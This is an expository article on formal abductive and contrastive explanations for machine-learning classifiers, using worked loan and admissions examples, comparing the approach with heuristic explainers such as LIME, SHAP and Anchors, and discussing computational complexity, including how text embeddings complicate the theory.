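# Formal abductive explanations for classifiers, and what changes when the input is text or a learned embedding

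## Classifiers, features, and how text becomes numbers

A formal abductive explanation accounts for a single decision of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It is a set of input items that, when held at their observed values, provably guarantee the decision whatever the rest of the input is. Removing any item from the set would lose that guarantee. This work is part of explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning systems produce the outputs they do, and it uses tools from logic and program verification. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the recent work to two research teams that independently sought a rigorous alternative to the mostly informal methods then in use. The early work dealt with tables and small images. Text fits the theory less easily, partly because of how a model turns words into numbers.

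### Inputs as lists of features

A classifier is a function. It takes an input and returns one class from a finite list: approve or reject, positive or negative, the digit 1 or the digit 3. A feature is one item of the input that an explanation can name, and each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. With $m$ features and domains $D_1, \dots, D_m$, the feature space is the product

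$$\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_m,$$

and the classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the set of classes. The feature space therefore contains every combination of values, including combinations that nobody has ever met.

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Alice applies for a loan. Her application is a table row with four yes/no features: male, employed, owns property, lives in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. (The rule is deliberately discriminatory because Liu and Lorini also study when a decision is biased.) Alice is a woman with a job who rents a flat in the centre, so her row is no, yes, no, yes, and the classifier rejects her. The rule accepts six of the $2^4 = 16$ possible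 applicants.

An image fits the same definition. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel is a feature and its brightness is the value, so an image has 784 features, compared with 9 to 32 in the paper's tabular datasets. If a pixel can take 256 levels of grey, the feature space has $256^{784}$ points, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of those points look like noise, but each counts as a possible input.

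To tell a 1 from a 3, Ignatiev and colleagues used a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and in the common design replaces negative sums with zero. Nobody writes the rule by hand; training adjusts the weights until the outputs match labelled examples. The trained network is still a function, though it is hard to read. The smallest example in Marques-Silva's survey has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\ 0)$ and returns class 1 when the result is above zero. Only $(0,0)$ gives class 0, and the other three inputs give class 1, so the network computes the logical "or".

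### From a sentence to a list of vectors

A language model has to convert text into numbers before it can process it. First it cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a finite list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Life of a Token* (2026) reports that vocabularies commonly range from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and that a token covers about four bytes of English text on average. Llama 2, from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and gpt-oss, from 2025, has one of 201,088, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026).

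Each token has a number that corresponds to a row in a lookup table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a fixed-length list of real numbers) that represents the token in all later computation. The table of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each, or more than a billion numbers in total (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The model learns these numbers along with its other weights (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025).

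An invented classifier of film reviews uses whole words as tokens and vectors with only two coordinates. Its input is the review "a dull but moving film".

| Position | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (0.0, 0.1) |
| 2 | dull | (−2.0, 0.4) |
| 3 | but | (0.0, −0.3) |
| 4 | moving | (1.0, 0.7) |
| 5 | film | (0.0, 0.9) |

The network receives ten numbers in this order. Suppose it adds the first coordinates and returns "positive" if the sum is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The sum here is −1, so the class is negative.

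Real sentiment classifiers work the same way, but with longer vectors and a less transparent last step. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) represents a text as a sequence $(w_1, \dots, w_l)$ of fixed length $l$ over a finite vocabulary $W$, with short texts padded with filler words. An embedding maps each word to a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the network maps the resulting $l \cdot d$ numbers to a class. La Malfa and colleagues trained the vectors on the sentiment task itself, which tends to place words that go with the same class near one another.

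The features in this setting are the word positions, five of them in the toy review. Individual coordinates would make poor features, because an explanation that cited coordinate 4,017 of the third word would not help a reader. (Where a model splits a rare word into several tokens, one word position takes up several rows of the table.) Each word position holds both a word from a finite list and a point in a continuous space. This matters little for images, since any grid of brightness values is a picture, even if it is only noise. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, stress that sentences instead form a discrete set, and that a point chosen between the vectors of "dull" and "moving" will usually not be the vector of any word.

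### Static and contextual embeddings

The lookup table gives "dog" the same vector in every sentence, so the embedding is static. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) describes these input vectors as context free, because they don't depend on the neighbouring tokens or the token's position. Many models then add information about position.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, does not stop there. It recomputes the vector at every position, layer after layer, by an operation called attention. From the current vector at position $i$, the layer computes three new vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is then

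$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so the new vector is a weighted average of values from across the sentence, with more weight on positions whose keys match the query. In encoder models such as BERT, which Serret describes as better suited to classification, the average runs over the whole sentence. In decoder models such as the GPT family it runs over the current position and the earlier ones. Either way, the vector at "dog" now depends on other words, and it has become a contextual embedding. A final step turns the vectors of the last layer into a class.

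In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector depends on its context. He collected sentences that share a word, such as one about a dog running on a road and another about a dog trying to get some bacon, and ran them through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He then compared the shared word's vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On average, the similarity was lower in higher layers. In the last layer of GPT-2, a word's vectors in two different sentences were hardly more alike than the vectors of two random words. A single fixed vector per word would account for less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors, on average. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", so ambiguity was not the main cause of the variation.

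The 5% figure is specific to those three models, which are now old and small. Dependence on context is more general because it follows from the formula for attention. This makes "holding a word fixed" ambiguous in a transformer. Fixing the word in the text fixes its row in the lookup table, but its vectors in later layers still change when the neighbouring words change.

### Proof and sampling

Suppose we claim that the loan classifier rejects everyone who is neither male nor a property owner. Four of the sixteen possible applicants fit that description, differing only in whether they have a job and whether they live in the centre. The classifier rejects all four, so the claim is true. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that it rejects everyone who has a job and lives in the centre, and any male applicant who fits that description is one.

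Checking every case quickly becomes infeasible. If "dull" stays fixed in the toy review and any of 30,000 words can fill each of the other four positions, there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ texts to check. Testing a random sample is feasible but can't rule out exceptions. If a thousand texts drawn at random all come out negative, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the texts come out positive, but that could still be as many as $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ texts. The estimate also holds only for the way the sample was drawn, and an adversary or an unusual writer chooses words differently.

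A proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one, without checking each one. Suppose the inputs to the earlier two-input network can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, then $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is at least 0.5 for every value of $x_2$, so the class is always 1. For networks of realistic size the arithmetic is far longer, and a program called a verifier does it. As Casadio and colleagues explain, the sets to be verified, typically regions around the vector of a known text, are also infinite, so verifiers solve systems of constraints or carry upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer.

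Such a proof holds only for the set of inputs in its statement. It also does not show that the decision is right. For example, the loan classifier provably rejects Alice, but the rule it applies is unjust.

### Why a highlighted word guarantees nothing

Most explanations that people see are a few highlighted words or a ranked list of features. LIME, SHAP and Anchors all produce explanations using samples or approximations. LIME, one of the best-known tools, randomly changes the input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them to score the features. SHAP scores features by approximating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Anchors searches for a short rule, such as "the review contains these two words", under which the class stays the same in a large share of sampled inputs.

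In the toy review, "dull" contributes −2 to the sum, the largest contribution of any word in absolute value, so any sensible tool would highlight it. If the first coordinate of "masterpiece" is 3 and that word replaces "film", the sum for "a dull but moving masterpiece" is 2 and the class is positive, even though "dull" is still in the same place. The highlight correctly reflected how much "dull" contributed, but it was not evidence that the word was enough to guarantee the original class.

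The same thing happens with real tools. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained boosted trees on a table of animals. Boosted trees classify by adding up the scores of many small decision trees. The model classed the pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave the reason as no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian. Six features together did force "reptile": no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

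They then checked, on five datasets, how often some input in the feature space met the conditions in an Anchors explanation but received a different class. This happened for 3.0% of the explanations on a lending dataset, 99.7% on a dataset called german, and more than 80% on four of the five datasets. Some inputs in a feature space combine values that never occur together in practice, and an explanation arguably should not be faulted for failing on those. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports consistently low correctness for LIME, SHAP and Anchors specifically when the check uses no background knowledge about which feature values go together. But the explanation for the pit viper fails on a real input, because the toad is an ordinary row of the same dataset. Even when only 3.0% of explanations fail, someone with a single explanation cannot tell from the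 highlighted features whether it holds everywhere.

An abductive explanation identifies parts of an input that were enough for the classifier's decision. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) words the question as why the classifier assigned this class to this input. For Alice, the explanation is her gender and the fact that she doesn't own property, and checking four applicants proves that these were enough. For the film review, the explanation would be a set of word positions, and whether it is correct depends on which words or vectors could have appeared in the other positions.

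## Sufficiency and minimality: the definition of an abductive explanation

The bank rule that rejected Alice doesn't use the city-centre column, so we can state it with three features. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the applicant has a job, $x_2$ be 1 if the applicant is a man, and $x_3$ be 1 if the applicant owns property, with each being 0 otherwise. The classifier returns class 1 (accept) when $x_1 \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$ is true and class 0 otherwise. It accepts a man who has a job and owns his flat, represented by $(1,1,1)$. This decision has two explanations, and only one of them includes his gender.

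### The definition

Take an instance $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ with class $c = \kappa(v)$, and number the features from 1 to $m$. A set $X$ of features is a sufficient set if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

In words, every input that agrees with the instance on the features in $X$ gets the same class. The other features can take any values in their domains, in any combination.

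An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. This minimality condition excludes features that aren't needed to guarantee the decision. Without it, the whole application form would count as an explanation of every decision the bank makes.

With three features there are only eight sets to try for the man's loan.

| Fixed features | An input that agrees on them but gets class 0 | Sufficient? |
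|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | no |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | no |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | no |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | no |
| 1, 2 | none exists | yes |
| 1, 3 | none exists | yes |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | none exists | yes |

The AXps are therefore $\{1,2\}$ (having a job and being male) and $\{1,3\}$ (having a job and owning property). The full set $\{1,2,3\}$ is sufficient but not minimal.

The full set is always sufficient, since the only input that agrees with the instance everywhere is the instance itself. Every decision therefore has at least one AXp, which in the worst case is the trivial explanation that lists the entire input. Sufficiency is also monotone. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves fewer inputs to check, so the larger set is sufficient too. To test whether a sufficient set is minimal, it is therefore enough to try removing each feature individually.

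An AXp starts from one instance, but its guarantee covers the whole feature space. Marques-Silva (2026) calls this combination "localized" in *Trustable Explainable AI*. If the set $\{1,3\}$ is an AXp for one man's loan approval, then the bank also accepts every woman who has a job and owns property.

### Where the definition came from

Two groups reached this definition independently within a year. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. Such a classifier is still a function from feature values to yes or no. They converted this function into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, and then used prime implicants, an idea from the theory of Boolean functions. An implicant is a conjunction of conditions that forces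 a function to be true, and it is prime if dropping any condition would mean it no longer does so. The loan rule has two prime implicants, $x_1 \land x_2$ and $x_1 \land x_3$.

As Liu and Lorini point out, a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier. An AXp must also be true of the instance. For a man who has a job but rents, $(1,1,0)$, only the first of these prime implicants is true, so $\{1,2\}$ is the only explanation for his loan. Shih and colleagues called such sets prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations.

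By contrast, Ignatiev and colleagues' early 2019 conference paper on tables and handwritten digits assumed only that constraints in some logical language could describe the model and that a reasoning program could answer questions about those constraints. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) credits them with covering a much wider range of classifiers. The two definitions are equivalent, according to Marques-Silva, and "abductive explanation" is now the more common name, though some authors prefer "sufficient reason".

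Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. In logic, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, a set of available hypotheses and a manifestation, which is the thing to be explained. An explanation is a set of those hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the manifestation. Here the theory is the encoded classifier, the hypotheses are the statements "feature $i$ has value $v_i$", and the manifestation is the predicted class. Marques-Silva wrote out this translation in full in response to doubts about the connection in a 2025 paper. The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory because the instance makes them all true together. A doctor's hypothesis may be wrong, but the values in a loan application are already known, so the only open question is which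 of them are needed to entail the predicted class.

### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

A rejected applicant often wants to know what would have changed the decision. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set $Y$ of features such that freeing them, with everything else fixed, allows another class:

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \land \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

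For the man with the job and the flat, $\{1\}$ is a CXp, because he would not get the loan without his job. He would still get it as a woman with property or as a man without it, but changing both features gives $(1,0,0)$, which the bank rejects, so the other CXp is $\{2,3\}$. Alice, who has a job, has two CXps of one feature each, because she would have got the loan if she had owned property or if she had been a man.

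A CXp specifies which features to change but not their new values, although the input $x$ that proves it contains one set of these values. It also addresses only the question "why not some other class?". With more than two classes, someone may want to know why the classifier did not choose a particular one. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call an explanation of this kind a targeted contrastive explanation, which their main theorem does not cover.

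A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. By the theorem, the AXps for a given decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other.

The loan example confirms this. To hit both $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, a set must contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Conversely, to hit both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, a set must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$.

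If a set $X$ shares no feature with some CXp $Y$, fixing $X$ leaves all of $Y$ free, so the class can change and $X$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $X$ is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on $X$ but has a different class. The features on which the two differ contain a CXp, which shares no feature with $X$. So the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the minimal ones are the AXps. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp.

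Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which describes how to find the parts of a system that could be causing a fault. The statements "the applicant has these feature values" and "the class is not 1" contradict each other. An AXp is a minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction, and a CXp is a minimal set whose removal ends it.

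Two facts follow that help when nobody can list every explanation. A feature that forms a CXp by itself, such as having a job in this example, belongs to every AXp. Marques-Silva also notes that a feature belongs to some AXp if and only if it belongs to some CXp. A feature that is in no AXp or CXp, such as living in the city centre, is irrelevant to the decision.

### Minimal, smallest and necessary

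The word "minimal" hides an ambiguity that the loan example is too small to show. Shih and colleagues also describe a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. It admits a student with "yes" for all four, and the decision has three AXps:

- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, first-time applicant and exam;
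- first-time applicant, exam and good grades.

All three are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature destroys the guarantee. Only the first is a smallest explanation, meaning that no other AXp has fewer features. Examining the second alone doesn't reveal that a shorter one exists, because the shorter one uses grades, which the second leaves out. Shih and colleagues call for the smallest subset in their introduction, but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality.

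Finding a smallest explanation is generally harder, because a program has to rule out every smaller set. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, report that in early experiments the extra work did not significantly reduce the size of explanations. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, consider the effort worthwhile because people can more easily check and act on a short explanation. They work with linear classifiers that may decline to decide, for which smallest explanations take much less computation to find than for general models.

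Sufficiency is also easy to confuse with necessity. Being male belongs to an AXp for the man's loan, but the bank would have accepted a woman with the same job and flat. Only the job is in every AXp, and the literature calls such a feature AXp-necessary. Even an AXp-necessary feature is necessary only while the other features keep their values. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1. The only AXp for the instance $(1,0)$ contains both features, so both are AXp-necessary, but reversing both values gives $(0,1)$, which also has class 1.

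An AXp also doesn't weight its features as SHAP and LIME do. It is a set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any one were removed. The two kinds of output can differ on whether a feature matters at all. In an example in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), both LIME and SHAP gave weight to a person's relationship status, which was irrelevant in the sense just defined.

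### When one decision has many explanations

A single decision can have thousands of AXps, which makes it awkward to call any one of them the reason for the decision. For example, a classifier might take twenty yes/no features and return 1 when at least ten are "yes". When all twenty are "yes", any ten features form an AXp and no smaller set does, so this one decision has 184,756 explanations of equal size.

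Real counts are usually lower, but they can still be large. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. One Republican's classification had 30 AXps, the shortest of which contained nine votes. Across all the decisions this classifier could make, no AXp had fewer than nine votes, which is more than half the record. Ignatiev and colleagues used boosted trees with 50 trees per class and listed every AXp for every instance in six datasets. The average number per decision ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on the german dataset.

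Having more than one AXp matters because someone has to choose which to show. The bank can tell the man that his job and his property guaranteed the loan, which is true and provable, and leave out the other AXp, which cites his gender. If a program stops at the first AXp it finds, the choice is accidental, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tries to remove features.

Showing a smallest explanation narrows the choice, but several explanations may tie for smallest. Both explanations of the man's loan decision have two features, and the Republican's classification has two explanations of nine votes each. Length is also the wrong criterion for someone who suspects discrimination, because the suspect feature may appear only in a longer explanation.

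A program can instead enumerate all the AXps. Hitting-set duality makes this practical for some models, because AXps can guide the search for CXps and vice versa. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) reports that the full list is often short, although it can be exponentially long in the worst case. In the boosted-tree experiment, complete enumeration took an average of 0.1 to about 17 seconds per decision, depending on the dataset. A complete list would reveal the gender explanation, but few readers would read 59 explanations of one decision on the german data. CXps can be easier to read, since they tended to be smaller than AXps in that experiment and often contained a single feature.

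Formal feature attribution condenses the list into one number per feature, the share of AXps that contain it. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps for the decision,

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

For the man's loan, the job scores $2/2 = 1$, and gender and property score $1/2$ each. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, call this an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. It certainly doesn't depend on which AXp a program finds first. When listing every AXp is infeasible, *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) describes an algorithm that approximates the scores by enumerating explanations for as long as time allows.

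The score also depends on how appearances are counted. In the admissions example, each of the four features appears in two of the three AXps, so all of them score $2/3$. Yet work experience and grades together are enough to guarantee admission, while the other two features guarantee it only in combination with a third. A weighted variant counts each appearance as one divided by the size of the explanation, which gives work experience and grades slightly higher scores than the other two.

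Another option is to return to Shapley values, the game theory method behind SHAP. Marques-Silva argues that SHAP's flaws come from the game its designers chose, not from Shapley values themselves, and describes a replacement game built on sufficient sets and modelled on measures of voting power. In a simple version of that game, features join a set one at a time in random order, and the feature that first makes the set sufficient gets the credit. The table compares the three scores for the admitted student.

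| Feature | Share of AXps | Weighted share | Shapley value, simple sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| First-time applicant | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Entrance exam | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Good grades | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

All three scores come from the same proved facts, but they differ on whether work experience matters as much as the exam, slightly more, or twice as much. The logic guarantees the list of explanations, but turning that list into a ranking also requires deciding what "importance" should mean.

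### The dispute with heuristic explainers

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, who work in the logic-based school, call formal explanation the "only viable alternative" for high-risk uses. They illustrate the point with a story in which a bank refuses Clive a loan. The bank's AI gives two reasons: he is between 30 and 45, and he earns between 50,000 and 70,000. This baffles his friend Bessie, because the same bank approved her loan for exactly the same reasons.

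Sufficient sets can't produce this result, because if that age and income range guaranteed a refusal, the bank would have refused Bessie too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev connect the story to the measured failures of Anchors. They also object that two model-agnostic tools, or one tool run in different ways, may give unrelated explanations of the same decision.

Their criticism extends to models that many people consider self-explanatory. A decision tree's output is usually explained by listing the tests along the path the input followed. Suppose a tree for the loan rule tests gender first, then property, then work. For a woman with a job and a flat, the path is "not male, owns property, has a job". The first item is superfluous, because $\{1,3\}$ is sufficient, and misleading, because it suggests that being a woman helped her. In experiments that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite, often more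 than 80% of the paths in a tree contained superfluous tests.

The story about the two friends is a fair criticism of a tool presented as giving the reason for a decision. It is less fair as a criticism of Anchors, which is meant to ensure only that most inputs meeting its conditions get the same class. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. Heuristic scores that lack a guarantee are not necessarily arbitrary, either. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to separate real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For 100 images, they compared the pixels in the smallest CXps, about 60 of the 784 per image, with the same number of pixels that SHAP ranked highest. On average, 40% of the pixels matched, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The CXps also helped explain why SHAP highlighted some unexpected pixels at the edges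 of images. The generator had left grey marks there, and changing a single edge pixel was often enough to change the class.

Defenders of heuristic tools can reply that these tools work on large models without access to their internals. LIME and Anchors only send inputs and read the outputs, so they can explain a model that a company offers as an online service, whereas a proof requires the model itself, with all its weights. Fernandes and Rocha, who favour formal methods, attribute the popularity of LIME and Anchors to this flexibility. They also found that Anchors gave shorter explanations than their own method, but those explanations were less faithful to the model.

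Marques-Silva and Ignatiev answer that heuristic tools have their own requirement, which is access to data. These tools need to know what typical inputs look like, and the training data may be unavailable or out of date. One compromise keeps the definition of an AXp but replaces the feature space with a finite collection of recorded inputs and outputs. This removes the need for the weights, but the guarantee then covers only the recorded cases.

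Whether formal methods are too slow depends on the kind of model. Fernandes and Rocha found their method for linear classifiers orders of magnitude faster than Anchors. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that computing an AXp for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, also takes less time than running Anchors. The objection is strongest for neural networks. Marques-Silva dates the first experiments on AXps for these networks over the whole feature space to 2019 and concedes that there have been "no observable improvements since then".

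## How these explanations are computed for tables and images

A short loop can compute an abductive explanation for any classifier if a program can perform the sufficiency check. These checks take almost all of the computing time. One explanation can take a fraction of a second for a small table and several hours for a network that classifies traffic signs. Much of the research since 2019 has therefore tried to make the checks faster or reduce their number.

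### Freeing one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed, which is always a sufficient set, and goes through the features one at a time in some order. It frees each feature and runs a sufficiency check on those still fixed. If the check passes, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again permanently. For the man with the job and the flat, the instance $(1,1,1)$, two opposite orders give different results.

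| Order | Feature to free | Still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 (job) | 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | fix again |
| | 2 (male) | 1, 3 | none | leave free |
| | 3 (property) | 1 | (1,0,0) | fix again |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 (property) | 1, 2 | none | leave free |
| | 2 (male) | 1 | (1,0,0) | fix again |
| | 1 (job) | 2 | (0,1,0) | fix again |

Testing the features for removal in the order 1, 2, 3 gives $\{1,3\}$ (job and property), while the order 3, 2, 1 gives $\{1,2\}$ (job and gender). Anyone who wants an explanation without a particular feature can test that feature first, because the check on all the others passes exactly when some AXp omits it.

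One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone. The algorithm tested feature 1 with features 2 and 3 fixed. Freeing more features later only adds inputs that could break the guarantee, so a feature that failed once would fail again. With $m$ features, the algorithm runs $m$ checks. Variants such as QuickXplain test features in groups, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that their worst-case number of checks is also proportional to $m$. They trace the deletion algorithm to 1991 work on contradictory linear constraints, and mention a claim that it is implicit in John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843.

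The same loop finds a contrastive explanation if it starts with every feature free and fixes each one only if the class can still change afterward. For the man's loan, it returns $\{2,3\}$ when it tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, and $\{1\}$ when it tries them in the order 3, 2, 1.

### Finding a smallest explanation

Deletion can miss a shorter explanation. For the student with work experience, a first application, a passed exam and good grades, work experience and grades are enough. But if the algorithm tries to free grades first, the check passes, and the algorithm ends with the other three features.

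To find a smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues used a loop that learns from counterexamples. It keeps a list of feature sets, empty at first, and repeats two steps:

1. Find a smallest set $h$ that shares a feature with every set on the list.
2. Check whether $h$ is sufficient. If it is, return it. Otherwise take the counterexample, note the features on which it differs from the instance, and add them to the list as a new set.

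For the student, the loop might run as follows.

| Round | Smallest hitting set $h$ | Counterexample differs on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | work experience, grades |
| 2 | work experience | first application, grades |
| 3 | grades | work experience, exam |
| 4 | exam, grades | work experience, first application |
| 5 | work experience, grades | none exists |

A sufficient set has to hit every group of features whose change alters the decision, so it can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set. If that hitting set is itself sufficient, it is a smallest explanation. The method is called an implicit hitting-set loop because it lists only as many contrastive explanations as it needs, rather than all of them. In this example, four of the five were enough. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. La Malfa and colleagues later adapted the loop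 to text, using adversarial attacks to find many of the counterexamples.

### The check for different kinds of model

In both procedures the check is a search for a counterexample, and the set is sufficient if none exists.

For some models this takes almost no computation. The loan rule is monotonic, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection, so a program can check an acceptance by setting every free feature to 0 and evaluating the rule once. For a decision tree, a program can go through each leaf that predicts a different class and check whether the fixed values rule out the path to it.

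A linear model adds up one contribution per feature and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose the sum is 5 above the threshold and three features could lower it by at most 1, 2 and 4. Letting the first two vary could lower the sum by at most 3, which can't change the class, but letting all three vary could lower it by 7, which can. Freeing the features that could lower the sum least, and stopping before the class could change, frees as many as possible and so yields a smallest explanation.

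Ensembles of trees are harder, because the value of a free feature that is worst for one tree may be harmless for another. Programs translate the ensemble into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which searches for yes/no values that make the formula true, or to an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. For neural networks, the usual tool is a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which handles linear inequalities over real numbers and integers.

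Complexity theory makes these differences precise. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, as we can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it. For neural networks, finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) identify this as a main obstacle to explaining larger networks. Proving sufficiency means proving that no counterexample exists, so that problem is in the complementary class, coNP.

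To confirm that a set is an AXp, a program also has to find a counterexample for each feature it might drop. For random forests, deciding whether a set is an AXp is complete for $D^p$, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. Computing one AXp then takes $m$ calls to a solver for NP problems. Finding a smallest explanation is harder because it involves deciding whether there is a small set for which every completion keeps the class. The alternation of "there is" and "every" makes this problem hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, the level above NP. Even for decision trees, where one AXp can be computed in polynomial time, finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard.

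These are worst-case results, so they don't show which explanations are practical to compute. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev classify explanations for random forests and boosted trees as hard to compute in theory but effectively computable in practice, and those for neural networks as hard in both theory and practice.

### A neural network as a set of constraints

The step in which a neuron replaces a negative weighted sum $a$ with zero is known as ReLU. The encoding that Ignatiev and colleagues used splits the sum into two non-negative parts and adds an on/off variable $z$:

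$$a = t - s, \quad t, s \ge 0, \quad z \in \{0,1\}, \quad z = 1 \Rightarrow t \le 0, \quad z = 0 \Rightarrow s \le 0.$$

At least one part must be zero, so $t$ is the neuron's output.

The one-neuron network that computes "or" has $a = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ and returns class 1 when $t > 0$. It assigns class 1 to the instance $(1,0)$. If $x_1$ can vary while $x_2$ stays at 0, the solver finds $x_1 = 0$, which gives $a = -0.5$, $t = 0$ and class 0. If $x_2$ can vary while $x_1$ stays at 1, $a$ is at least 0.5, so $t$ cannot be 0 and the constraints have no solution. The only AXp is therefore $\{1\}$.

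Each neuron can be on or off, so for $n$ neurons there can be up to $2^n$ combinations. Solvers discard most of them early, but the computation required still rises steeply with $n$.

In their early paper on tables and handwritten digits, Ignatiev and two colleagues concluded that their experiments confirmed that the approach scales. But three years later, two of the three, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, wrote that the initial evidence "could hardly be considered encouraging".

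Later reruns of the 2019 method show why. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) timed it on 20 MNIST digits. An explanation took 73 seconds on average for a network with four layers of eight neurons, and more than 450 seconds with six such layers. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) tested it on Australian, a table with 14 features. A batch of explanations took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 150 seconds with three layers, and 6,156 seconds with four layers, a total of 64 hidden neurons.

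### Intervals, and what a failed proof means

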